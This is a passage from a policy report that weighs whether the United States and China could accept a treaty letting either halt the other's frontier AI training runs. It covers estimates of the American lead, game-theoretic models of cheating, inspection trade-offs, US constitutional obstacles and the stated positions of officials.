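A government that feared AI enough to accept a foreign veto would still have to consider how its rival would use that veto. China might halt a training run in Texas because the model looks dangerous or because Chinese companies need time to catch up, and it would give the same reasons in both cases.

The United States, as the leader, would worry that China could object to one American run after another, on pretexts that nobody could quickly disprove, while its own developers closed the gap. Some influential Americans already think the country can't give up any of its lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at only six to nine months and added, "So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes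 a similar argument from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

China, as the follower, would worry about a halt that never ends. The United States could build the best models, declare further training too dangerous and refuse to lift the halt. The halt would then freeze both programs with the American one ahead, even if American officials were sincere about the danger. Gromyko made much the same complaint about atomic energy in 1946.

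### How long the lead is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind the best American ones. Researchers usually find an older American model that performs about as well as the newest Chinese one, then count the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. It finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The average matches the figure Finke used.

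The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used a method from school testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solved. By this measure, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

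DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. But CAISI is part of one of the two governments that would be negotiating, so Chinese officials might not accept its numbers.

The American lead also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber skills. The lead was therefore about six months overall but only about four in cyber skills, which matter most if China fears attacks on its power grid.

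China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That percentage is a poor guide to how many months China is behind, because good models get similar scores on easy tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of school mathematics problems, against 100 for GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 against GPT-5.5's 78.

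AI rankings change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The lead may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, suggested it could reach nine months, because Washington had restricted the renting of chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy. That was a journalist's projection. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add two months to Epoch's seven, because American companies often keep finished models to themselves for months, so counting from public releases understates their lead.

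Better measurement might not reassure the leading country. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. In Qian's view, Americans discount the tests that show China behind and look for hidden Chinese strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it can't turn that power into frontier models without advanced chips. If Qian is right, an American government might refuse a halt trigger even if its lead were much longer than any plausible halt.

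### How a halt could shrink the lead or preserve it

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and China halts the American program for six. If Chinese developers keep up their usual pace, the lead falls to one month.

But that pace depends partly on American companies. Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones, which is called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If they advanced at half speed when they had no new American models to learn from, the six-month halt would leave the United States four months ahead. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose some of its lead in a slowdown, but probably not all of it.

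This is some comfort to the leader, but it may not last. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If those defences hold, a future American halt would slow Chinese progress less.

A halt in both countries can also shrink the lead if it leaves them free to build chips. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth a little over three months. Suppose China doubles its stock of chips during a year-long halt, while American companies, with nothing large to train, buy none. The ratio would fall to eight, and the lead would shrink from seven months to about four after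 training resumes.

If American companies kept buying chips during the halt, they could come out of it further ahead, because China would find it difficult to keep up. Epoch AI points out that export controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive for China, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next chip will have about one twenty-fifth of the low-precision computing speed of Nvidia's Rubin R200.

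Better methods are harder to stop than new chips, because a limit on training compute does not cover them. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lead equals about 8 points. Suppose half of the yearly gain, 7 points, comes from methods that researchers can develop in small experiments. If researchers in both countries continue these experiments during a year-long halt, the lead stays at 8 points. If American companies move their researchers to other work and Chinese companies don't, the lead falls to 1 point. The conversion between months and points is rough, since Epoch AI found in early 2026 that an 8-point gap between downloadable and closed models amounted to only four months.

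A strict limit could instead preserve the American lead for years, as China would fear. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model from 2025, with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, 15 times the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate they cite, developers would need about two and a half years of better methods to match Qwen3-Max with a new training run at the limit. Until then, both countries would mostly depend on the models they had when the treaty began, and the American ones would be better. The draft's limits on research could make the wait longer.

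### Whether a government would keep the agreement

Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI. Each can keep complying or secretly break the rules to get ahead. When one discovers the other cheating, it abandons the limits as well, and both race. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a government of an agreement that both sides keep. They set it at 1.
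- U(W) is the value of winning the race and avoiding catastrophe, relative to U(C). A government with U(W) = 2 would value winning twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for example through a war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a government wins the race if it is the first to defect, meaning to break the agreement.

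Losing the race is worth zero, and so is a catastrophe. A government that defects therefore gains something only if it avoids catastrophe and wins. Cooperation holds when the expected value of defecting is less than the value of the agreement:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie take U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1 as their main case. Cooperation then holds as long as P(W|D), the probability of winning by cheating, is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A government would have to put its odds of winning at about three to one before cheating made sense.

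They chose both inputs, the value of winning, U(W), and the risk of catastrophe, by judgment. U(W) could be anywhere from 2 to 10 if governments valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, but near 1 if governments cared only about keeping what they have. The risk estimate started from a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised this to 10 percent because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than a future in which governments might coordinate. The threshold is sensitive to the value of winning. With U(W) set to 2 and the same risk, it falls from 0.74 to about 0.56.

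Detection matters because it affects P(W|D), the chance that a side wins if it defects. If inspectors quickly catch a cheat and the other side still has unrestricted chips, that side can respond at once, and the first to defect has little more than an even chance of winning, well below 0.74. If chips enforce the rules instead, a government that secretly bypassed them would face a rival whose chips were still locked, and its chance of winning might be well above 0.74. Verification without enforcement also has a weakness, because both sides could immediately use their unrestricted chips for the most dangerous kinds of work if the agreement collapsed.

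### A correction to the model

Aarne and Petrie also state that if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), cooperation holds whatever the odds of winning. This doesn't follow from their inequality.

The hardest government to keep in the agreement is one that is certain to win, so set P(W|D) to 1. The condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1. Dividing by U(W) gives 1 − P(doom) < 1/U(W), and so:

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

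For U(W) = 1.5, the correct cut-off is one third, while theirs is two thirds. The two formulas agree only when U(W) = 2. When U(W) is below 2, their cut-off is too high, which is harmless because any risk above it is also above the correct one. When U(W) is above 2, their cut-off is too low. If U(W) = 4, their formula implies that cooperation holds whenever the risk exceeds 25 percent, but the correct cut-off is 75 percent. At a 30 percent risk, a government certain of winning would value racing at 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, nearly three times the value of the agreement.

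Neither cut-off should be taken too literally. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a government far enough ahead could use some of its lead to race more carefully. That would lower P(doom), and the danger alone might then not be enough to keep it from racing.

### Whether the leader would join

The same inequality can describe the decision to join, where P(W|D) is a government's chance of winning without an agreement. Aarne and Petrie write that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join, given plausible values for the other terms.

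With the main parameter values, which put P(doom) at 10 percent, the leader would not join the agreement. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. If P(doom) is 20 percent, racing is worth 0.96, so the leader joins. The threshold is a P(doom) of about 17 percent. The follower joins in both cases because it has only a 20 percent chance of winning, which makes racing worth 0.27 to it when P(doom) is 10 percent and 0.24 when it is 20 percent.

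Aarne and Petrie's model has no term for a rival that abuses its power to halt, so this report adds one. Let f be the loss a government expects from abusive halts, on the same scale as the other values. The agreement is then worth 1 − f, and a government joins only if that is more than the value of racing. In the table, U(W) is 1.5, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, and the follower has a 20 percent chance.

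| P(doom) | Value of racing to the leader | Largest f the leader accepts | Value of racing to the follower | Largest f the follower accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | None; it refuses even at f = 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

At a risk of 0.2, the leader accepts an expected loss of at most 0.04. If an abusive halt would destroy a fifth of the agreement's value, the leader would refuse to join once it put the chance of such a halt above one in five. The follower could accept almost any amount of abuse. So in this model the leader's fear matters far more than the follower's, and it is what prevents an agreement.

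The leader's tolerance also depends heavily on how far ahead it believes it is. If it put its chance of winning at 75 percent, it could accept an f of up to 0.10. At 85 percent, racing would be worth 1.02 and it would refuse altogether. Nobody knows how to turn a lead of six or nine months into a chance of winning, so a government's estimate could easily be wrong by more than those ten percentage points.

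### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The follower looks so willing mainly because losing the race is worth nothing to it in the basic model. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic, since a state would presumably rather be dominated by another country than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth half as much as the agreement and the risk stays at 0.2, the follower values racing at 0.8 × (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.56, so it would accept an f of up to 0.44 instead of 0.76. The leader values racing at 0.8 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.04, so it refuses. It refuses whenever losing is worth more than a quarter of the agreement, so its consent in the basic model depends on the assumption that losing is worth very little.

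The model also gives both governments the same beliefs. If the leader puts the risk at 10 percent and the follower puts it at 30, the leader still stays out, because it decides by its own estimate. Governments may also value victory differently. If the leader thought winning was worth 2, it would not join until it put the risk above 37.5 percent. Each government would have to guess the other's values, and might mistake a sincere fear of catastrophe for a wish to catch up.

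Finally, each government chooses once, with fixed odds of winning. In a real agreement the two sides would deal with each other for years, and the prospect of a halt in return could discourage either from abusing one. But the odds could also change during the agreement, and the leader would have to consider its position after that.

### Promises about a future balance of power

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight wars when a bargain would spare both sides the losses. One of his answers was that governments can't always commit to keeping a bargain. A side that will be stronger later can promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The side that expects to decline may therefore prefer to fight now, even if both sides understand the situation perfectly.

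A leader deciding on a foreign veto faces a milder form of this problem. Suppose it joins the agreement with an 80 percent chance of winning and a P(doom) of 0.2, and several halts reduce its chance of winning to 60 percent. The value of racing to the leader falls from 0.96 to 0.72. Its threat to leave is now less convincing, so the follower can demand better terms, such as more computing power under the limits. The follower might promise at the start not to do this, but it would have good reason to break the promise later. A leader that expects this could refuse to join even when the original agreement is better for it than racing.

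The follower also has a commitment problem. A lead preserved by a halt is useful to the leader mainly if training resumes, because the leader would then start ahead. To accept a halt, China would have to believe either that the United States would not use this advantage against it or that China could stop the United States from doing so.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure countries that fear it would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. A country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face few once AI has made it far more powerful. Its intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or power changes the current ones. Public promises may not help much, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when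 doing so seemed to benefit the country.

Patell and Guest's reasoning also applies to a promise to use a halt only against real dangers. If a six-month halt could decide who wins the race, a government might consider the damage to its reputation from abusing the halt small in comparison. However, they think reassurance becomes easier when the other side is unsure that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. By the same logic, governments would accept a halt trigger more easily while they see a lead as commercially useful than after they come to see it as a matter of survival.

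### Enough inspection to trust, but not too much

Inspection could ease both fears. If the United States could see that Chinese developers had stopped, it would worry less about losing ground during a halt. China would also learn from inspections whether American companies were quietly extending their lead.

Inspectors who check compliance also learn things an adversary could use. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove a state is complying, without revealing so much that the state becomes less secure. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. They found this problem in the inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and in the Cold War arms race.

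In AI, how much an inspection would reveal depends on what the halt covers. Counting chips and measuring electricity to check for large training runs would reveal few secrets. But an inspector who had to check that a company in California had stopped improving its methods would need to read its code and follow its experiments, and could take home much of what keeps American companies ahead. ChinaTalk estimates that learning from American work already saves Chinese developers six months or more, which suggests how valuable such knowledge is.

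China would have secrets to protect as well. A full inventory of its chips would show the United States how well export controls were working and which data centres to attack in a war.

A treaty limited to large training runs would be the easiest to inspect without exposing secrets, but it would leave both countries free to improve their methods, which is one way the trailing country could catch up during a halt. Restricting that work too would require inspections that could reveal the leader's methods and so give away its lead. Chips that could prove they had obeyed a rule without revealing what they computed might eventually ease the problem.

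### Whether the threat of sabotage already restrains both sides

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the great powers can already stop each other from gaining dominance through AI. In their view, a state that tried would face sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating as far as strikes on data centres. They argued that because every government knows this, none can expect to win by racing ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

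If they are right, a foreign veto takes less from the leader than it seems to, because a rival would give notice and follow a procedure instead of attacking. The threat of attack would also lower the leader's chance of winning. In the model, if that chance falls from 80 percent to 60, racing is worth only 0.81 even at a P(doom) of 0.1, and the leader joins after all. It could then accept an f of up to 0.19.

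Critics doubt that the threat is so reliable. A government might not recognise a decisive training run until it was over, especially if the main advance was a better method rather than a bigger cluster. The target could also spread its computing across many sites, or retaliate and start a war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of a debate over how likely states are to attack a rival before it gains powerful AI. Other researchers think such attacks are much less likely. Some also doubt that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, because that country would first have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation.

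Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown that it would attack the other's data centres to stop a training run, so it is hard to say how much this threat restrains them. If the country in the lead doubts the threat, it will still put its chance of winning near 80 percent and see a halt trigger as a new power for its rival. A country that takes the threat seriously has a reason to prefer a formal halt, but it would still want to know whether its rival would give up sabotage in exchange for the halt trigger or keep both.

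## Whether the United States could accept

The United States leads China in frontier AI, so it would lose more from a halt. The president in office in November 2026 also objected on principle to outside control of AI. A later president might not object but would still need Congress to act, because a foreign order to stop a training run does not bind an American company until Congress gives it legal force.

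### What the Trump administration has said

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes that he has often warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

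His officials had held the same position for more than a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" global governance of AI by international bodies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He also called the fear of existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In a 2025 statement to the UN disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive", but also predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), and again at the Security Council that September.

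These statements contain two separate objections, one of which is about competition. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, as quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A mutual halt would at least address this objection, because the Chinese would have to stop too. The think tank suggests that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind, but admits it might not.

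The other objection is about who decides. Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' own representatives would make their laws and that other countries should likewise make their own, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). China can't meet this objection by offering better terms, because any foreign veto lets someone outside the country decide.

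Trump has been less consistent about guardrails. On 24 September, before his talks with Xi in Washington, he said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Eight weeks later, back from Shenzhen, he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for Trump and noted that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. China's account of the meeting says Trump called for cooperation on AI but describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

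The phrase "the two of us" may be the most useful part of the announcement, because Trump could probably defend a bilateral limit without contradicting himself. His complaint about "globalist" rules fits a UN agency better than a bargain with Xi. But a bilateral veto would be severe, since no third member could outvote an unreasonable partner.

Frudd (2026) reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump also told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A single 60-day stop would cost far less, at roughly $720 million for a gigawatt data centre. The risk of repeated halts could cost far more than a single stop, because investors value AI companies for their expected growth.

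Other officials have described cooperation in narrower terms. Bessent said in his 10 November speech that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that American officials were discussing certain security threats with allies.

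### How a halt order would become American law

Under the Constitution, the President can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it, and neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s.

The Senate has approved arms agreements with rivals. It voted 93 to 5 in 1988 for the treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and 71 to 26 in 2010 for the New START limits on long-range nuclear weapons. But it has also rejected treaties that required much less. In 2012 a convention on the rights of people with disabilities won 61 votes to 38, five short of two-thirds, after opponents warned that it threatened American sovereignty. The convention was close to existing American law, and its expert committee could only make recommendations. The law of the sea convention has never reached a floor vote.

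A President can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both houses of Congress to approve an agreement as an ordinary law. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. Such a law needs a majority in the House and usually the votes of 60 senators, the number required to end debate. A 1961 arms control law requires either a treaty or legislation for any commitment that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way. It is unclear whether a private company's AI model would count as an armament, but a President who tried to avoid the question would probably face a fight with Congress.

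An agreement that the President makes alone is enough for the incident channel. But it can't impose a new legal duty on an American company, and the next President can drop it, as Trump dropped the Iran nuclear deal.

Even a treaty approved by the Senate may not be enforceable in American courts. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners, most of whom had not been told by police that they could contact their consulate, and ordered it to review their cases. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. One of the prisoners, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the state did not have to comply. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to follow the ICJ's decisions, but the justices held that American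 courts could not enforce that promise without legislation, and that the President could not turn it into domestic law by himself. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

An AI treaty with similar wording would have the same weakness. Suppose each party "undertakes to comply" with halt orders, and China obtains one on day 40 of the 120-day run in Texas. The United States would have an international duty to stop the run, but the company would not, and no judge could make it stop until Congress passed a law. The run might be over by then. China would therefore be unwise to rely on the treaty unless such a law was already in force.

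That law would raise the harder question of whether Congress can let a foreign government's decision bind an American company. A federal appeals court considered a related question in 2006. The member countries of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, meet to decide how much of certain banned chemicals each may still use. An environmental group argued that one of these decisions was binding in American law. The court disagreed and said that treating it as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would be giving lawmaking power to an international body.

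Some precedent supports the other side. Since 1989, panels of Americans and Canadians have been able to review certain import duties on Canadian goods in place of American courts, and their decisions are binding. Opponents sued, but the courts dismissed the challenge without deciding whether the panels were constitutional. Defenders of an AI law could also argue that Congress itself would be ordering the stop and that the foreign notice would only trigger it. The Supreme Court might accept this argument for a narrow rule about large training runs, but it would be less likely to accept a council that could rewrite the rules each year.

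Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting an American official decide whether each foreign notice was valid, but a foreign government would not have a veto if that official could reject its notice.

### Whether the government can stop a company's training run

Washington might sometimes want to honour a Chinese request, because it agreed about the danger or wanted to avoid a crisis. Its power to do so is doubtful, because no federal statute plainly allows the President to order a company to stop training a model.

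In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A President who closed a data centre without authorisation from Congress would risk the same result.

Several existing laws might help the government stop a training run, but none fits well. The Defense Production Act lets the President put government orders first and allocate scarce materials. President Biden used it in 2023 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, until Trump revoked his order in 2025. Using the Act to shut down a run would stretch it much further. The main emergency economic powers apply to property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and there might be no such interest when an American company trains its own model in Texas. Export controls cover what leaves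 the country or reaches foreign nationals.

The Trump administration has nonetheless used such powers more aggressively than its speeches suggest. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's release of two models, Mythos and Fable, removing them from the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The think tank calls this a secret licensing system in all but name, under a "voluntary framework" that the government has refused to publish. So American officials will hold back an American product when they fear it enough. But these models were already finished, and the officials acted on their own judgment. Neither case shows that the government could stop a company from training a model, or that it would do so at China's request.

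A company could also challenge a halt on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. McBride and Thierer make a version of this argument in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), writing that limits on what AI systems can do could also limit speech and knowledge, and that foreign governments might press the United States to give up constitutional protections. A rule based on the number of arithmetic operations would probably be easier to defend than an order to stop a model because of the answers it could give, since the rule would apply to every model regardless of its output.

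The company might also ask for compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, which suggests that a 60-day stop would not either. A permanent shutdown, or a kill switch that destroyed the chips, would give the company a much stronger claim.

Congress could settle most of these doubts by requiring licences for large training runs, as it has for nuclear reactors since 1954. Federal regulators can order a reactor to shut down, and few people consider that unconstitutional. The government would need such a law even to keep a voluntary promise to stop training runs, and Congress could pass it without giving any foreign state a say.

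### How the United States has treated international courts

The United States once agreed to let an international court judge its conduct, including its use of force, without its consent to each case. In 1946 it accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which allowed other countries that had done the same to sue it. The Senate added an exception for domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". Senator Tom Connally, who wrote the exception, had torn up a copy of the UN Charter in San Francisco to defend the Security Council veto.

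In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the Reagan administration had tried to exclude Central American disputes from the court's jurisdiction for two years, with immediate effect. The judges held that they could hear the case anyway. In January 1985 the administration withdrew from the proceedings, and that October it gave six months' notice that it would stop accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The court ruled against the United States in June 1986. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution.

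This is probably the closest precedent for an American response to an unwelcome halt. The United States had consented to the court's authority and withdrew that consent when the court used it on a matter of security. After the ruling on the Mexican prisoners, it also withdrew from the agreement that had let Mexico bring the case. An AI treaty might last longer if its benefits were greater, since a President who defied a Chinese halt would also lose the right to halt Chinese runs. The ICJ gave the United States no comparable power over Nicaragua.

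The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, provoked a stronger reaction. In 2002 Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which forbids most cooperation with the court and authorises the President to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans it detains. The Senate had backed the measure 75 to 19, with support from many Democrats. But the United States had never joined the ICC, and the court's critics objected largely because it could prosecute Americans anyway for crimes in member countries. An AI treaty would bind the United States only if it signed, so the 2002 law is weaker evidence than the Nicaragua case.

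American governments have been more willing to admit foreign inspectors than to accept foreign vetoes. For 13 years, under the missile treaty that the Senate approved in 1988, Soviet and later Russian inspectors could watch the gates of a privately run rocket motor plant in Utah. They could measure what left and report a violation, but they could not close the plant.

### Who wants a slowdown, and on whose order

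Domestic pressure for restraint grew quickly in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter that more than 1,300 people signed and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. According to the Center for American Progress, the letter warned of a real risk that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. It asked the government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers did not say what those efforts should be, so the letter is evidence of support for a slowdown, but we can infer little from it about support for a foreign veto.

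Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. Its head, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But he has also argued that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead. Under that condition, a democracy with a seven-month lead could accept a halt of a few months, but not one that China could extend indefinitely, and perhaps not a series of short halts.

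Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI took their concerns to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for common standards and faster reporting of incidents. These proposals were more modest than ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026) suggested when it described the company heads as pleading with the UN for controls. Neither is reported to have asked the UN for a power to stop training.

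Think tanks have been cautious too. The Center for American Progress proposed that Washington and Beijing define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, form a working group on pacing, and share research on how to control AI. The center cautions against expecting a treaty from the dialogue, and none of its five proposals would let either country halt the other's AI program. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), Werbach sees frontier safety as a shared interest, much like preventing accidental nuclear war. But he doubts that either government would give up its ability to use AI in dangerous ways, since many of those uses also have military or intelligence value.

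McBride and Thierer would reject any binding agreement. They argue that authoritarian governments would cheat while the United States kept its word, and that inspectors could not check compliance without deep access to companies' models and data, which they are unlikely to get. The risk of cheating is a good reason to distrust promises, but it is a weaker objection to a halt enforced through both countries' chips. The difficulty of checking compliance is a stronger objection to limits on research than to limits on large training runs, which inspectors could partly monitor from outside.

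Some members of Congress want to go further than the companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some Republicans are open to regulation too. When others in the party tried in 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. But Congress could do everything Ansari asked without giving China any power.

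Democrats also worry about bargaining with Beijing. After Trump's visit there in May, ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which considers treaties before the full Senate does, said in a statement that he had failed to advance any important American objective. They warned that talks on trade and AI must not weaken American leverage over China, according to Traders Union's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI*. A Democratic Senate might therefore pass stricter AI laws and still reject letting China trigger a halt.

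Polls show that many Americans would accept slower progress:

- In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI development. About 51 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it.
- In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation concerned with technology and security, gave 3,128 adults a choice. They could keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.
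- Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. It reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built.

All three polls came before the incidents of 2026, so support may be higher now. But none of the questions mentioned a foreign government. In the Gallup survey, about four in five people also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many must have wanted both the rules and the lead, which makes sense if they pictured American officials writing the rules. It would be useful to ask people whether China should be able to stop a run that American officials considered safe. Support for that would very likely be much lower.

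Voters have also turned against data centres. KJZZ reports that people in both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they opposed unlimited building. They were mostly concerned about pollution and noise, which a senator could respond to by restricting construction.

### Which vetoes Washington might accept

As long as Trump keeps to his stated position, the United States will not accept any binding foreign veto. He would reject a council that could halt American training runs even if American allies held most of the votes, because he objects to any outside control. Letting China halt American runs would also conflict with Bessent's insistence that the United States "must stay ahead". Chips that needed Chinese signatures to operate would be even harder to accept, because an American President could not override that requirement in an emergency.

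A blocking veto like the one in the Security Council is the partial exception, because the United States would give up almost nothing by accepting it. Trump might still refuse to join the council because it looked like global governance, but he could make a similar arrangement directly with Xi, under which large runs stopped only when both governments agreed. The "joint guardrails" could take that form, or they could be only the incident channel. Trump has changed his position often enough that what he said in November is weak evidence of what he would sign.

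A different president could go further without the Senate by promising to consider any Chinese warning within a few days and to ask the company to wait in the meantime. The largest American developers might agree, since OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some training after the incidents of 2026. China could request a pause and expect an answer, but it could not force the company to wait, and a later president could end the arrangement on taking office.

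With a sympathetic Congress, that president could probably get a law allowing American regulators to stop dangerous runs, and perhaps a treaty with fixed compute limits and inspections. Senators accepted similar limits on missiles. A short halt started jointly by several states is less likely but possible, particularly if it required the vote of at least one American ally and expired automatically. The Senate would almost certainly demand a national security exception, like the one that lets the President refuse chemical weapons inspectors.

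The United States would be less likely to let China stop an American training run unilaterally. A President would need 67 senators for a treaty, or 60 senators and a House majority for legislation, to give a rival more control over American technology than senators in 1947 were willing to leave to Britain. A disaster that both countries blamed on AI might produce those votes. Without one, no plausible Senate would approve a halt that China could start and prolong by itself, or chips that needed China's signature to keep working.

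## Whether China could accept

Chinese officials speak more warmly about global AI governance than Trump does. They have called for an international institution to govern AI, and one of their ambassadors has told the UN that humanity needs a stop button. But they also defend each country's right to develop AI, and they have not, in any known official statement, offered another government the power to stop a Chinese training run.

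### What China has asked for

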